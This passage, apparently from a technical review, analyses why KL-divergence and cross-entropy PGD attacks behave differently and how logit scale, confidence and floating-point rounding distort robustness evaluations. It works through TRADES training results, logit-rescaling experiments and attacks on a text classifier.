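Every KL weight is zero at the clean input, so the attack needs a random start, and its first step depends on the noise. The cat picture has a clean output of about (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) for cat, dog and fox. If the noise shifts it to (0.660, 0.252, 0.088), the KL weights are +0.007 for dog and −0.002 for fox, and the attack moves towards dog. If the noise shifts it to (0.670, 0.238, 0.092) instead, the weights are −0.007 and +0.002, and the attack moves away from dog, the class it was closest to reaching. The cross-entropy weights for dog and fox hardly differ between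 the two starts, at 0.252 and 0.088 for the first and 0.238 and 0.092 for the second.

### Curvature around the clean input

With no slope at the clean input, the shape of the loss nearby depends on its second derivatives. If a small perturbation changes the logits by $\Delta z$, then

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta z^{\top} \left( \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\top} \right) \Delta z$$

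where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with the clean probabilities on its diagonal. The right-hand side is half the variance of the logit changes when each class counts in proportion to its clean probability. For the earlier change of the cat picture's logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1.5, 1.4, 0), the approximation gives 0.075, close to the exact 0.082. With all logits 10 times larger, it gives 0.002, while the exact value is 0.313. A confident output thus puts the clean input at the bottom of a very flat basin whose sides rise steeply further out.

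With two classes, the matrix has one independent entry, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the confidence. The loss is about $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)$ times the squared change in the gap between the two logits. The last two columns give the exact KL divergence when this gap changes by 1.

| Clean confidence | $p(1-p)$ | Gap narrows by 1 | Gap widens by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0070 | 0.0037 |
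| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.000072 | 0.000037 |

Raising confidence from 50% to 99.99% divides the curvature by 2,500. The sign step discards this factor, just as it discards the length of the cross-entropy gradient. But 32-bit rounding becomes a problem sooner for the KL loss, because each KL weight is the difference of two nearly equal numbers.

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) used this expansion before TRADES did, to find the small perturbation that changes a network's output most, so that training could make the output smoother. In terms of the input, the matrix becomes $F = J^{\top}(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top})J$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. The perturbation of a given Euclidean length with the largest approximate loss points along the dominant eigenvector of $F$. The method finds that vector by power iteration,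 which takes a random direction, computes the KL gradient a tiny distance along it, rescales the result to unit length and repeats. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), a later paper on the method, reports that a single repetition was enough for good results on several benchmarks. An $\ell_2$ PGD step from a tiny random displacement moves in much the same direction.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, measured the largest eigenvalue of $F$ for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Its median was 0.14 after adversarial training with PGD and 0.30 after TRADES. The eigenvalue was at most 0.01 on 34% of the images for the PGD-trained network and on 24% for the TRADES-trained one. At 0.01, a perturbation of length 0.5 raises the approximate KL loss by only about 0.001. Flat basins therefore occur in trained networks,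 but the eigenvalue alone is not enough to identify their cause. It is small when the clean output is very confident, but also when the logits barely respond to the input, which would be real robustness.

### The random start decides the direction

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so if $\delta$ maximises the second-order approximation, $-\delta$ does too. However, one of them may lead towards the class boundary and the other away from it.

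For a linear classifier with two classes, the KL gradient is a fixed vector multiplied by $p'_w - p_w$, the change in the wrong class's probability. Each PGD step therefore pushes that probability further in the direction the random start moved it. If the start raises it, PGD reaches the most damaging point within the budget. If the start lowers it, PGD ends at the point where the classifier is most certain of the right answer. Uniform noise is equally likely to do either, so a single KL run misses about half of the images that cross-entropy PGD would break, at any level of confidence. With ten independent restarts per image, the expected share of misses falls to about one in a thousand.

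The KL loss does have a slight bias towards errors. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) analyses the same two-class linear model and compares the best perturbation towards the boundary with the best one away from it. For a small $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon$ and weight vector $w$, the KL divergence in the direction of the boundary is larger by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\, p(1-p)(2p-1)\, \epsilon^3 \lVert w \rVert^3$$

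This is a third-order term, and it is zero at a confidence of 0.5. In the table above, narrowing the gap by 1 produces no higher a loss than widening it by 1 at 50% confidence, but nearly twice the loss at 99.99%. An attacker who tried both directions and kept the higher loss would therefore choose correctly at any confidence above 50%, but PGD only climbs the loss on whichever side the noise put it.

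Deep networks are not linear, and with more than two classes some weights may change sign, so the figure of one half does not apply in these cases. Random noise may also lower the true class's probability on average, which would help the attack.

### Reversing the KL divergence

Papers differ on which output comes first in the KL divergence. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) both write the TRADES term with the perturbed output first. Part of the difference may be notation, because PyTorch's KL function takes the perturbed output as its first argument but computes the divergence from clean to perturbed.

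The mathematical difference is real, however. The reversed loss is $\sum_i p'_i \log (p'_i / p_i)$, and its derivative with respect to a perturbed logit is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{rev}}}{\partial z'_j} = p'_j \left( \log \frac{p'_j}{p_j} - L_{\mathrm{rev}} \right)$$

The reversed divergence also vanishes at the clean input and has the same second-order expansion, so attacks that use it still depend on the random start. In the two-class model, its third-order term, which favors the boundary, is twice as large as that of the forward divergence.

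The two directions of the KL divergence behave differently further from the starting point. When the perturbed output gives nearly all its probability to one class, right or wrong, the reversed loss saturates because all its weights go to zero, regardless of the clean output. The usual direction keeps a gradient there unless the clean output was just as certain of the same class.

### Confident and unconfident clean outputs

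When the clean output gives the true class a probability close to 1, the KL loss is close to the cross-entropy, $-\log p'_y$. Their gradients become nearly equal once the wrong-class probabilities have grown well beyond their clean values. Suppose a wrong class has a clean probability of 0.0001. If the random start raises it to 0.00011, its weight is 0.00011 in the cross-entropy gradient but only 0.00001 in the KL gradient. At a probability of 0.01, the weights are 0.01 and 0.0099. A KL attack on a confident image therefore begins with small gradients that depend on the random start, and it behaves like a cross-entropy attack only if the early steps raise the wrong-class probabilities enough.

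An unconfident clean output causes a different problem, because an attack can then increase the KL loss by making the classifier more certain of the right answer. For example, if the clean output is (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and the first class is the true one, the attack can increase the loss by raising the first probability.

| Perturbed output | Correct? | KL, usual direction | KL, reversed | Cross-entropy |
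|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | yes | 1.68 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) | no | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | no | 2.14 | 1.09 | 4.61 |

If an attack can reach only the outputs in the first two rows, maximising either KL divergence selects the correct, more confident output, while maximising cross-entropy selects the misclassified one. If the attack can also reach the output in the third row, the KL maximum is a misclassification. Maximising KL divergence therefore misses the error when the attack can push the classifier only slightly over a decision boundary but a long way into the true class.

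How much confidence protects against this is easy to calculate. Moving from (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) widens the gap between the true logit and each wrong one by 4.3. The same widening from a clean output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) adds only 0.07 to the KL loss, because the loss counts each wrong class's decline in proportion to its clean probability. Errors, on the other hand, become expensive to miss. A misclassified point leaves the true class with at most half of the probability, and merging the wrong classes into one can only lower the divergence. For a clean true-class probability $p_y$ of at least 0.5, any error therefore has a KL loss of at least

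$$\log 2 + p_y \log p_y + (1 - p_y)\log(1 - p_y)$$

This is 0.60 at $p_y = 0.98$, far above the 0.07, and 0.69 at 0.9999. At 0.5 it is zero, so the bound gives no protection.

The extreme case is a logit scale $s$ close to zero, where all classes have nearly the same probability. The loss then approaches

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{s^2}{2K} \sum_{j} \left( \Delta z_j - \overline{\Delta z} \right)^2$$

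with $\overline{\Delta z}$ for the average change in the unscaled logits. Nothing in this formula identifies the true class. The attack looks for the largest change in the relative logits, whatever it does to the prediction. Cross-entropy at the same scale at least still lowers the true class.

### In what sense the strength is unpredictable

A KL attack is deterministic once the network, image, settings and starting noise are fixed. But two runs that differ only in the noise can push in opposite directions, so the success of a single run is unpredictable. Across networks, higher confidence makes the KL loss a better guide to errors but flattens it around the start. Knowing that one network is more confident than another is therefore not enough to tell which of them a KL attack will underestimate, or by how much.

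These conclusions come from the formulas alone, so how often the failures occur in practice remains to be measured. An experiment could do this by running the KL attack on one trained network at a range of logit scales, with a fixed perturbation budget and number of steps, and recording the success rate at each scale. A limited search found no such experiment, though one may exist.

*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) is the closest study. It trained networks at different softmax temperatures and attacked them through the classification loss. Its analysis finds that at high training temperatures the attack gradient is small and points towards all the wrong classes at once, which makes the best direction hard to find. This matches how cross-entropy behaves at a low logit scale. But networks trained at different temperatures also differ in their weights and class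 boundaries, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of confidence. The study also does not use a KL attack.

Model extraction, where an attacker trains a "student" network to copy a "victim" network using only the victim's answers, provides related evidence. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020), a third network generates images on which the two disagree as much as possible. Truong and colleagues hypothesise that as the student approaches the victim, the KL gradient with respect to the image becomes small compared with the gradient of the summed absolute logit differences. The formula above explains why. The KL weights are differences between two outputs that are becoming equal, while an absolute difference keeps a slope of magnitude 1 however small it gets. In their experiments, the absolute logit loss produced more accurate copies. This result supports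 the vanishing-gradient argument, but the setting differs from an adversarial attack because the two outputs came from different networks on the same image, and success meant a better copy rather than a misclassification.

### Changing the attack loss inside adversarial training

Most measurements of KL attacks come from training. TRADES minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x, y) + \beta \max_{x'} L_{\mathrm{KL}}(x, x')$$

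The cross-entropy term keeps the classifier accurate on clean images. Zhang and colleagues added the KL term, weighted by $\beta$, to push the decision boundary away from the data. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the cross-entropy on the perturbed images. In both methods, the attack maximises an inner loss to produce the perturbed images, and training then minimises an outer loss, which may differ from the inner one.

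Gowal and colleagues combined both outer losses with three inner ones: cross-entropy, KL divergence and the margin loss. They trained 28-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with ten PGD steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. For each combination they trained two networks and kept the one with the better validation result. They then ran a 40-step PGD attack on the margin loss and a stronger set of attacks. The stronger set consisted of AutoAttack's step-size-adapting version of PGD, run with cross-entropy and with the DLR loss, and a targeted search on the margin loss. The last column is for networks also trained on 500,000 extra images.

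| Outer loss | Inner loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-40 | Robust accuracy, strong attacks | Strong attacks, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Adversarial training | KL | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% | 56.89% |
| Adversarial training | margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% | 55.18% |
| TRADES | cross-entropy | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% | 58.98% |
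| TRADES | KL | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | margin | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% | 57.82% |

In ordinary adversarial training, replacing cross-entropy with KL raised clean accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.3 points. The drop in robust accuracy is much larger than the run-to-run variation, which was only about 0.2 points across ten repetitions of the cross-entropy baseline. Both changes would be expected if the KL attack produced milder training images. With the TRADES outer loss, cross-entropy was the better inner loss by 0.85 points without extra data, but KL was better by 0.47 points with it. A KL attack is evidently not always a poor choice when the network is also minimising KL.

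The margin loss did worst. Networks trained against it had the best or nearly the best accuracy under PGD-40, which maximises the same loss, but their accuracy fell by up to 6.35 points under the stronger attacks. The accuracy of the KL-trained networks fell by only 1.7 to 2.6 points. Gowal and colleagues interpret the margin-loss result as gradient masking. A loss that works well for testing may therefore be a bad choice for training, where the network can adapt to the attack.

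These figures measure the networks that each attack helped to train, not the success of each attack on a common network. The strong attacks in the table also all use gradients, so masking that defeats every gradient-based attack would have gone unnoticed. However, Gowal and colleagues ran the complete AutoAttack on their final, larger models, which they trained with TRADES, and the results agreed closely with those of their own attacks. One model scored 57.14% under their attacks and 57.20% under AutoAttack.

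### TRADES runs that look more robust than they are

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found TRADES runs in which the masking was severe. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, using ten KL steps per image and a budget of 8/255. Their default settings were $\beta = 3$, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. During training they tested the network with PGD-10, ten steps of the usual label-based PGD, and selected the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. Afterwards they tested that checkpoint with AutoAttack. Two runs with identical settings and different random seeds gave these accuracies:

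| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD-10 | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| AutoAttack's PGD, cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| AutoAttack's PGD, DLR | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack, all four combined | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The unstable network is more robust than the other under PGD-10 but only half as robust under AutoAttack. Most of the difference comes from Square Attack, which queries the network's outputs and uses no gradients. The network looks far more robust under the DLR loss than under Square Attack, even though the DLR loss does not depend on the logit scale, so confidence saturation alone cannot explain the gap.

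Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable when its PGD-10 accuracy was at least 8 percentage points above its accuracy under Square Attack. They ran ten seeds for each combination of $\beta$ and batch size at a learning rate of 0.1:

| $\beta$ | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

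A lower learning rate also helped. With $\beta = 3$ and batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05 and none at 0.01. Instability was rare on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run among six at $\beta = 1$ and none at higher values, which fits the small gaps that Gowal and colleagues found on that dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all three runs at $\beta = 3$ were unstable. Lowering the learning rate partway through training did not fix the runs with $\beta = 1$, whose accuracy averaged 28.8% under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

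At the default settings, then, the random seed determines whether TRADES produces a masked network. This third kind of unpredictability arises in training. The ordinary attacks that exposed the problem gave clear results on finished networks.

To diagnose the problem, Li and colleagues tracked how well PGD converged. Their main measure, the first-order stationary condition, is

$$\max_{\delta} \left\langle x + \delta - x^k,\ \nabla_x L(x^k) \right\rangle$$

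where $x^k$ is the image after $k$ attack steps and $\delta$ ranges over the perturbation budget. It estimates how much the loss could still rise within the budget if the gradient stayed the same. It is zero when the attack has reached a stationary point or the best corner of the budget. In the unstable run this measure jumped within an epoch, and the gradients at different attack steps stopped agreeing in direction, while PGD-10 accuracy fluctuated only slightly. Plots of the loss around the images were jagged. At the epoch where the trouble started, spikes in the gradient of the KL term coincided with spikes in the full training gradient, and the cross-entropy term stayed relatively stable.

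Accuracy on the KL-perturbed training images also approached accuracy on the clean ones and exceeded it in some epochs, which means the perturbations were helping the network classify. Li and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the KL attack. The analysis above suggests that this could happen because the attack uses no label. Moving the output away from its value on the clean image can correct a misclassified image, and it can strengthen the right answer on an image classified correctly with low confidence. This remains a conjecture because Li and colleagues did not report confidence or the direction of the output changes.

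In their most informative experiment, they changed only the inner attack, using label-based PGD-10 to generate the training images while keeping the KL term in the outer loss.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular TRADES runs | 53.4% | 24.4% | 20.1% | 4.3 |
| Unstable TRADES runs | 54.2% | 27.6% | 12.9% | 14.7 |
| Label-based inner attack | 50.3% | 24.2% | 20.0% | 4.2 |
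| Repaired TRADES runs | 52.9% | 24.5% | 20.0% | 4.5 |

The excess gap disappeared, which is good evidence that the KL attack in the inner loop contributes to the instability. Clean accuracy was about three points lower than in the regular runs. Gowal and colleagues saw no such drop when they made a similar swap on CIFAR-10, so it may depend on the dataset or settings. We can't tell from either experiment whether the KL attack fails in training because of flatness, bad starts or low confidence.

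The repaired runs in the last row kept the KL attack. Li and colleagues had noticed that some unstable runs recovered by themselves after an unusually large training step that briefly reduced clean accuracy, so they provoked such steps on purpose. Whenever the convergence measure exceeded a threshold, they added Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch and excluded the affected checkpoint from selection. This brought runs with the same seeds as the unstable ones back to regular levels. Another remedy, adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to tolerate small changes in its own weights, made the instability worse, and all ten runs at $\beta = 3$ were unstable.

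### Proposed changes to the KL loss

Several papers modify the KL loss, mostly to train better networks. Whether a modification also gives a better attack depends on how it affects the zero gradient at the clean input and the reward for reinforcing the true class.

The most direct change is to add cross-entropy to the KL divergence. Wei and colleagues maximise this sum to generate training images. Apart from a constant, the sum is twice the cross-entropy against the average of the true label and the clean output. For a clean output of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), that average is (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). The gradient at the clean input is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, so the attack no longer needs favourable noise to start in a useful direction.

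Wei and colleagues also want to prevent what they call pseudo-attacks, perturbations that raise the loss without changing the predicted class. The sum is less convincing for this purpose. In the worked example, it is 1.70 at the correct output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and 1.23 at the misclassified output (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), so maximizing it over these two outputs would still select the correct one.

The paper reports a robust accuracy of 70.15% on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 trained against attacks that maximise the sum of cross-entropy and KL divergence, compared with 62.37% for cross-entropy alone and 64.93% for KL alone. These numbers come from AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, so they aren't comparable with results at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The methods also differ in more than the attack loss. The KL-only result is from TRADES, which has its own outer loss, while the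 new method minimises cross-entropy on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. Varying the weight of the KL term from 0.1 to 2 changed accuracy only slightly, so much of the gain over cross-entropy alone probably comes from something other than the KL term.

Their other method drops the gradient steps and moves each image once along the dominant eigenvector of $F$. To reduce the computation, they obtain the eigenvector from a matrix with one row per class instead of one per pixel. The published algorithm adds the sign of the eigenvector times the budget without comparing the two opposite directions, so it is fully exposed to the sign problem. The networks it produced still scored 70.47% in the same $\ell_2$ test, slightly more than those trained with the summed loss. Under a ten-step Carlini and Wagner attack, they scored 55.25%, compared with 60.33% for the summed loss.

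*Improving the Robustness and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Confidence Threshold Reduction* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the KL loss by $e^{\gamma S}$, where $S$ is the standard deviation of the wrong-class probabilities and $\gamma$ is a weight. This factor raises the loss when an attack concentrates probability on one wrong class. Yang and colleagues argue that the plain KL loss mainly lowers the true class's probability, because the ratio $p_y/p'_y$ is much larger than the same ratio for a wrong class. At the start of an attack, however, all these ratios equal 1 and their effects cancel through softmax. The KL loss and its gradient are therefore both zero at the clean input, and they stay zero when the loss is multiplied by the new factor. The factor also does not easily make the loss rank errors above correct outputs. The misclassified output (0.30, 0.40, 0.30)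 has a standard deviation of 0.07 across its two wrong classes, and $\gamma$ would have to exceed 57 before it scored higher than the correct output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01).

Cui and colleagues use the gradients on both sets of logits to show that, for training, the KL loss is equivalent to a cross-entropy with the clean output as its target plus a weighted squared error between logit differences. The squared error acts only on the clean logits, which an attack holds fixed, so it has no effect on the attack. Their improved KL loss applies the squared error to the perturbed logits as well, and it weights pairs of classes by the average output for the true class instead of the output on the single image. On CIFAR-100, the KL baseline had a robust accuracy of 30.29% under AutoAttack. The first change alone gave 30.42% and both together 31.91%, with clean accuracy rising from 62.87% to 65.76%. Nearly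 all of the gain came with the class averages, which supply information about the label that the plain KL loss lacks. An attack that used the squared error as its loss would still need a random start, because the gradient is zero when the clean and perturbed logits are equal.

*D2R* (2025) likewise adds a squared error to the KL divergence, but takes the clean output from a separate guide network. Two networks rarely give identical outputs, so an attack that maximised this loss would normally have a nonzero gradient at the clean input. Following that gradient would move the attacked network's output away from the guide's prediction, which helps the attacker only when the guide is right.

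## Controlled experiments that rescale a model's logits

A direct way to measure how confidence affects an attack is to multiply one trained classifier's logits by several factors and run the same attack on each version. Because all versions have the same adversarial examples, any change in measured robust accuracy comes from the attack.

An adversarial example found on a rescaled copy also fools the original, so an attacker can use whichever scale works best. The one precaution is to read the predictions from the logits, because dividing the logits by a large enough number can make the 32-bit probabilities round to a tie even when the logits differ.

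### One network at four logit scales

Croce and Hein ran this experiment in the paper that introduced AutoAttack. They used a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained with the neural-level-sets method. Yu and Xu found logit gaps mostly in the thousands for this method. Croce and Hein divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and attacked 1,000 test images at each scale, using 100 steps of cross-entropy PGD and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. They recorded robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero on correctly classified images.

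With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits, with no other change to the attack, made its estimate of robustness much more accurate. The zeros help identify why PGD failed, since a gradient that merely pointed in a poor direction would still have nonzero entries.

The floating-point thresholds from the theory section suggest how much to divide the logits by. For an image with a logit gap of 2,000, dividing by 10 leaves a gap of 200, which is still beyond the underflow point of 103. Dividing by 100 leaves a gap of 20, where the gradient is no longer zero but lacks the term for the true class, so the attack may still not work properly. Only dividing by 1,000, which leaves a gap of 2, gives PGD an accurate gradient.

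Croce and Hein measured the error on the full test set with the undivided network, which classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly. Cross-entropy PGD with five random starts per image left accuracy at exactly 78.94% for each of three step sizes, with or without momentum (which carries part of each step over to the next). With the margin loss, the same six settings left accuracy between 40.21% and 42.30%, and AutoAttack left it at 40.22%. One would expect identical cross-entropy results if PGD never moved from its starting points and the random starting noise alone caused the 2.36-point drop from clean accuracy. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17% accuracy under attack, so the failed attack had not inflated their published figure.

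### FAB and a factor of one million

In their paper on FAB, Croce and Hein tested a single, much larger factor on a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. The network came from a 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues, who trained it with a new loss and without adversarial training.

| Attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy PGD, original logits | $\epsilon/10$ | 90.2% |
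| Cross-entropy PGD, original logits | $\epsilon/2$ | 90.2% |
| Cross-entropy PGD, logits divided by $10^6$ | $\epsilon/10$ | 12.9% |
| Cross-entropy PGD, logits divided by $10^6$ | $\epsilon/2$ | 2.5% |
| FAB, original logits | none | 0.3% |

At the original logit scale, the step size does not affect the result, which is again consistent with a zero gradient. After the division, the step size changes the result by more than 10 percentage points, so PGD still needs tuning. FAB needed neither rescaling nor step-size tuning, because its output does not depend on the logit scale and it has no step size.

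A smaller divisor might have worked better for PGD. Unless the original logits were about a million apart, dividing them by a million makes all ten probabilities almost equal, and cross-entropy then weights the nine wrong classes almost equally. Croce and Hein tested no intermediate scales, so their results can't settle this.

Pang and colleagues already knew that cross-entropy PGD did badly on their network and had run PGD on their own training loss instead. They reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%, which was still far too high. PGD on the margin loss comes close to FAB's result without any rescaling. In the AutoAttack paper, Croce and Hein report that it left the same network with a robust accuracy between 0.47% and 1.88% across their step sizes, with and without momentum. PGD could thus find the adversarial examples at the original logit scale once its loss no longer contained softmax.

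### A sweep across six orders of magnitude

In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) multiplied the logits of a TRADES network by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Accuracy under cross-entropy PGD changed markedly, while accuracy under their own attack, SI-PGD, stayed stable.

SI-PGD works with angles. A network's last layer usually computes the logit of class $k$ from a feature vector $f$ and a weight vector $w_k$:

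$$z_k = \lVert w_k \rVert\, \lVert f \rVert \cos\theta_k + b_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors and $b_k$ is a constant. SI-PGD drops the lengths and the constant and maximises the cross-entropy of $s\cos\theta_k$, with $s$ set to 15. Multiplying the logits by a positive factor does not change the angles, so the attack's stability follows from its construction.

The true-class probability can still round to 1 under SI-PGD, although Xu and colleagues argue that the gradient cannot vanish because cosines lie between −1 and 1. With $s = 15$, the gap between two scaled cosines can reach 30, which is too small for underflow but large enough for this rounding. The angles also do not fully determine the prediction when the classes' weight vectors differ in length or their constants differ. In that case, SI-PGD attacks a slightly different classifier from the one under test.

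An attack can be unaffected by rescaling and still be weak. Xu and colleagues also trained TRADES networks against SI-PGD, with an extra loss term based on the angles. As they raised $s$ from 10 to 60, accuracy under SI-PGD rose from 53.34% to 58.47%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly, from 50.05% to 49.06%. The DLR loss is also unaffected by rescaling. Croce and Hein found that PGD with this loss left the neural-level-sets network with between 44.45% and 57.45% accuracy, and that the plain margin loss reduced accuracy further at every setting.

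The sweep also includes scales far from the trained network's own. Yu and Xu found gaps of at most 10 in a TRADES network. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 turns a gap of 10 into 10,000, and dividing them by 1,000 turns it into 0.01. Because the experimenter chooses the scale, such experiments show how an attack performs at a given logit scale but not how often training produces that scale.

### Near-zero loss in conventionally trained networks

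Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, looked for the problem in networks whose logits had not been rescaled. They first trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). A black-box attack beat the white-box attack on this network, a common sign of gradient masking. Many of the images on which a single-step attack failed had a cross-entropy loss below $10^{-8}$. A loss that small requires a logit gap of more than about 18, which exceeds the 32-bit rounding threshold of 16.6, so ordinary training can produce logits large enough to make gradients inaccurate.

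They tried two ways to make the loss larger during the attack. One was to divide the logits by a constant. The other was to replace the true label with the second most likely class $t$ and lower the cross-entropy for that class. Changing the label to $t$ generally worked better, and the gradient shows why it avoids saturation. The direction that lowers the new loss is

$$\nabla_x \log p_t = \sum_j p_j\, \nabla_x (z_t - z_j)$$

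When the true class $y$ has nearly all the probability, this gradient is almost exactly $\nabla_x (z_t - z_y)$. The attack then follows the gradient of the margin loss, which does not shrink as confidence grows.

Near-zero loss was one of three causes of attack failure that Lee and Chandrakasan examined. Another was that common network components are not smooth. ReLU units pass on positive values and set negative values to zero, and max pooling passes on only the largest value in a group. A perturbation can switch which values get through, but the gradient at the original image does not reflect the switch. On the small network, a single-step attack with a budget of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units. Lee and Chandrakasan therefore used smooth approximations of both components to compute the gradient, without changing the network's predictions.

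They compared the two corrections at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 on eight networks trained without regularisation. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy under the single-step attack, then under PGD.

| Network | Standard attack | Near-zero loss corrected | Kinks corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
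| CIFAR-10, small | 19.50 / 2.55 | 10.79 / 1.68 | 18.41 / 2.54 | 8.74 / 1.67 |
| CIFAR-10, small with batch normalisation | 28.66 / 6.26 | 9.93 / 0.10 | 26.92 / 6.11 | 6.89 / 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 21.90 / 0.02 | 11.34 / 0 | 15.87 / 0.02 | 5.94 / 0 |
| SVHN, small with batch normalisation | 28.60 / 2.80 | 23.81 / 2.59 | 24.35 / 2.60 | 19.10 / 2.38 |
| SVHN, Wide ResNet | 49.74 / 4.06 | 45.46 / 3.73 | 39.69 / 3.79 | 34.30 / 3.69 |
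| TinyImageNet, VGG | 11.32 / 7.94 | 7.44 / 4.10 | 11.30 / 7.98 | 7.44 / 4.22 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG with batch normalisation | 4.16 / 0.64 | 3.22 / 0.48 | 3.82 / 0.68 | 3.06 / 0.48 |
| TinyImageNet, Wide ResNet | 19.78 / 2.02 | 3.36 / 0.40 | 18.24 / 1.58 | 2.88 / 0.36 |

Correcting for near-zero loss usually removed more false robustness than correcting for the kinks. The clearest exception under the single-step attack was the Wide ResNet on SVHN. The corrections helped PGD much less because it already caused nearly all the images to be misclassified without them.

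Even so, an error of a few percentage points can change which of two architectures looks more robust. Under standard PGD, the small CIFAR-10 network looked more robust with batch normalisation (6.26%) than without it (2.55%). After the correction for near-zero loss, it was less robust with batch normalisation (0.10%) than without it (1.68%).

The experiment does not fully isolate numerical failure, because the new target changes the loss as well as its size. Lee and Chandrakasan also applied the corrections only to images that the standard attack had failed to break. They gave standard PGD as many random starts as the corrected attack used in total, so that comparison is fair. The single-step attack has no random start, so the corrected version got an extra attempt, which may explain some of its larger gains.

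Results with weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, support their explanation. Smaller weights tend to produce smaller logit gaps, so fewer images should have a near-zero loss. When the small CIFAR-10 network was trained without weight decay, correcting for near-zero loss lowered its accuracy by 8.71 percentage points under the single-step attack and 0.87 under PGD. With weight decay, the reductions were 4.48 and 0.19 points.

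The third cause of failure remained after both corrections. A Wide ResNet trained with excessive weight decay kept 7.11% accuracy against five PGD steps with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, while the same architecture without regularisation kept 0.12%. After 100 steps, the first network's accuracy had also fallen below 0.1%. PGD needed fewer gradient computations to succeed when it started along the direction of greatest curvature in the loss. Strong weight decay therefore reduced one source of false robustness but introduced another, which a short attack would not have revealed.

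### Extreme confidence in text classifiers

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) made overconfident and underconfident versions of a model by changing only the temperature. Their main example is DeBERTa, a language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its average confidence on clean reviews was 97.08% in the original, 99.98% in the overconfident version and 50.00007% in the underconfident one. The lowest possible confidence with two classes is 50%.

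Raina and colleagues ran four attacks that change words or characters: BAE, TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug. All four are score-based, which means they choose edits by measuring how the output probabilities change when they delete or replace a word. Raina and colleagues describe DeepWordBug as white-box, but the title of the paper that introduced it calls it black-box.

Raina and colleagues also tested two remedies. For calibration, they chose the temperature that made the correct labels of a validation set most probable. For temperature search, they chose the temperature at which DeepWordBug was most effective on the validation set. In both cases, they ran the attack on the rescaled classifier and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the unmodified one. Accuracy on clean reviews was 88.96% throughout.

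| Classifier and remedy | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Overconfident | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Overconfident, calibration | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
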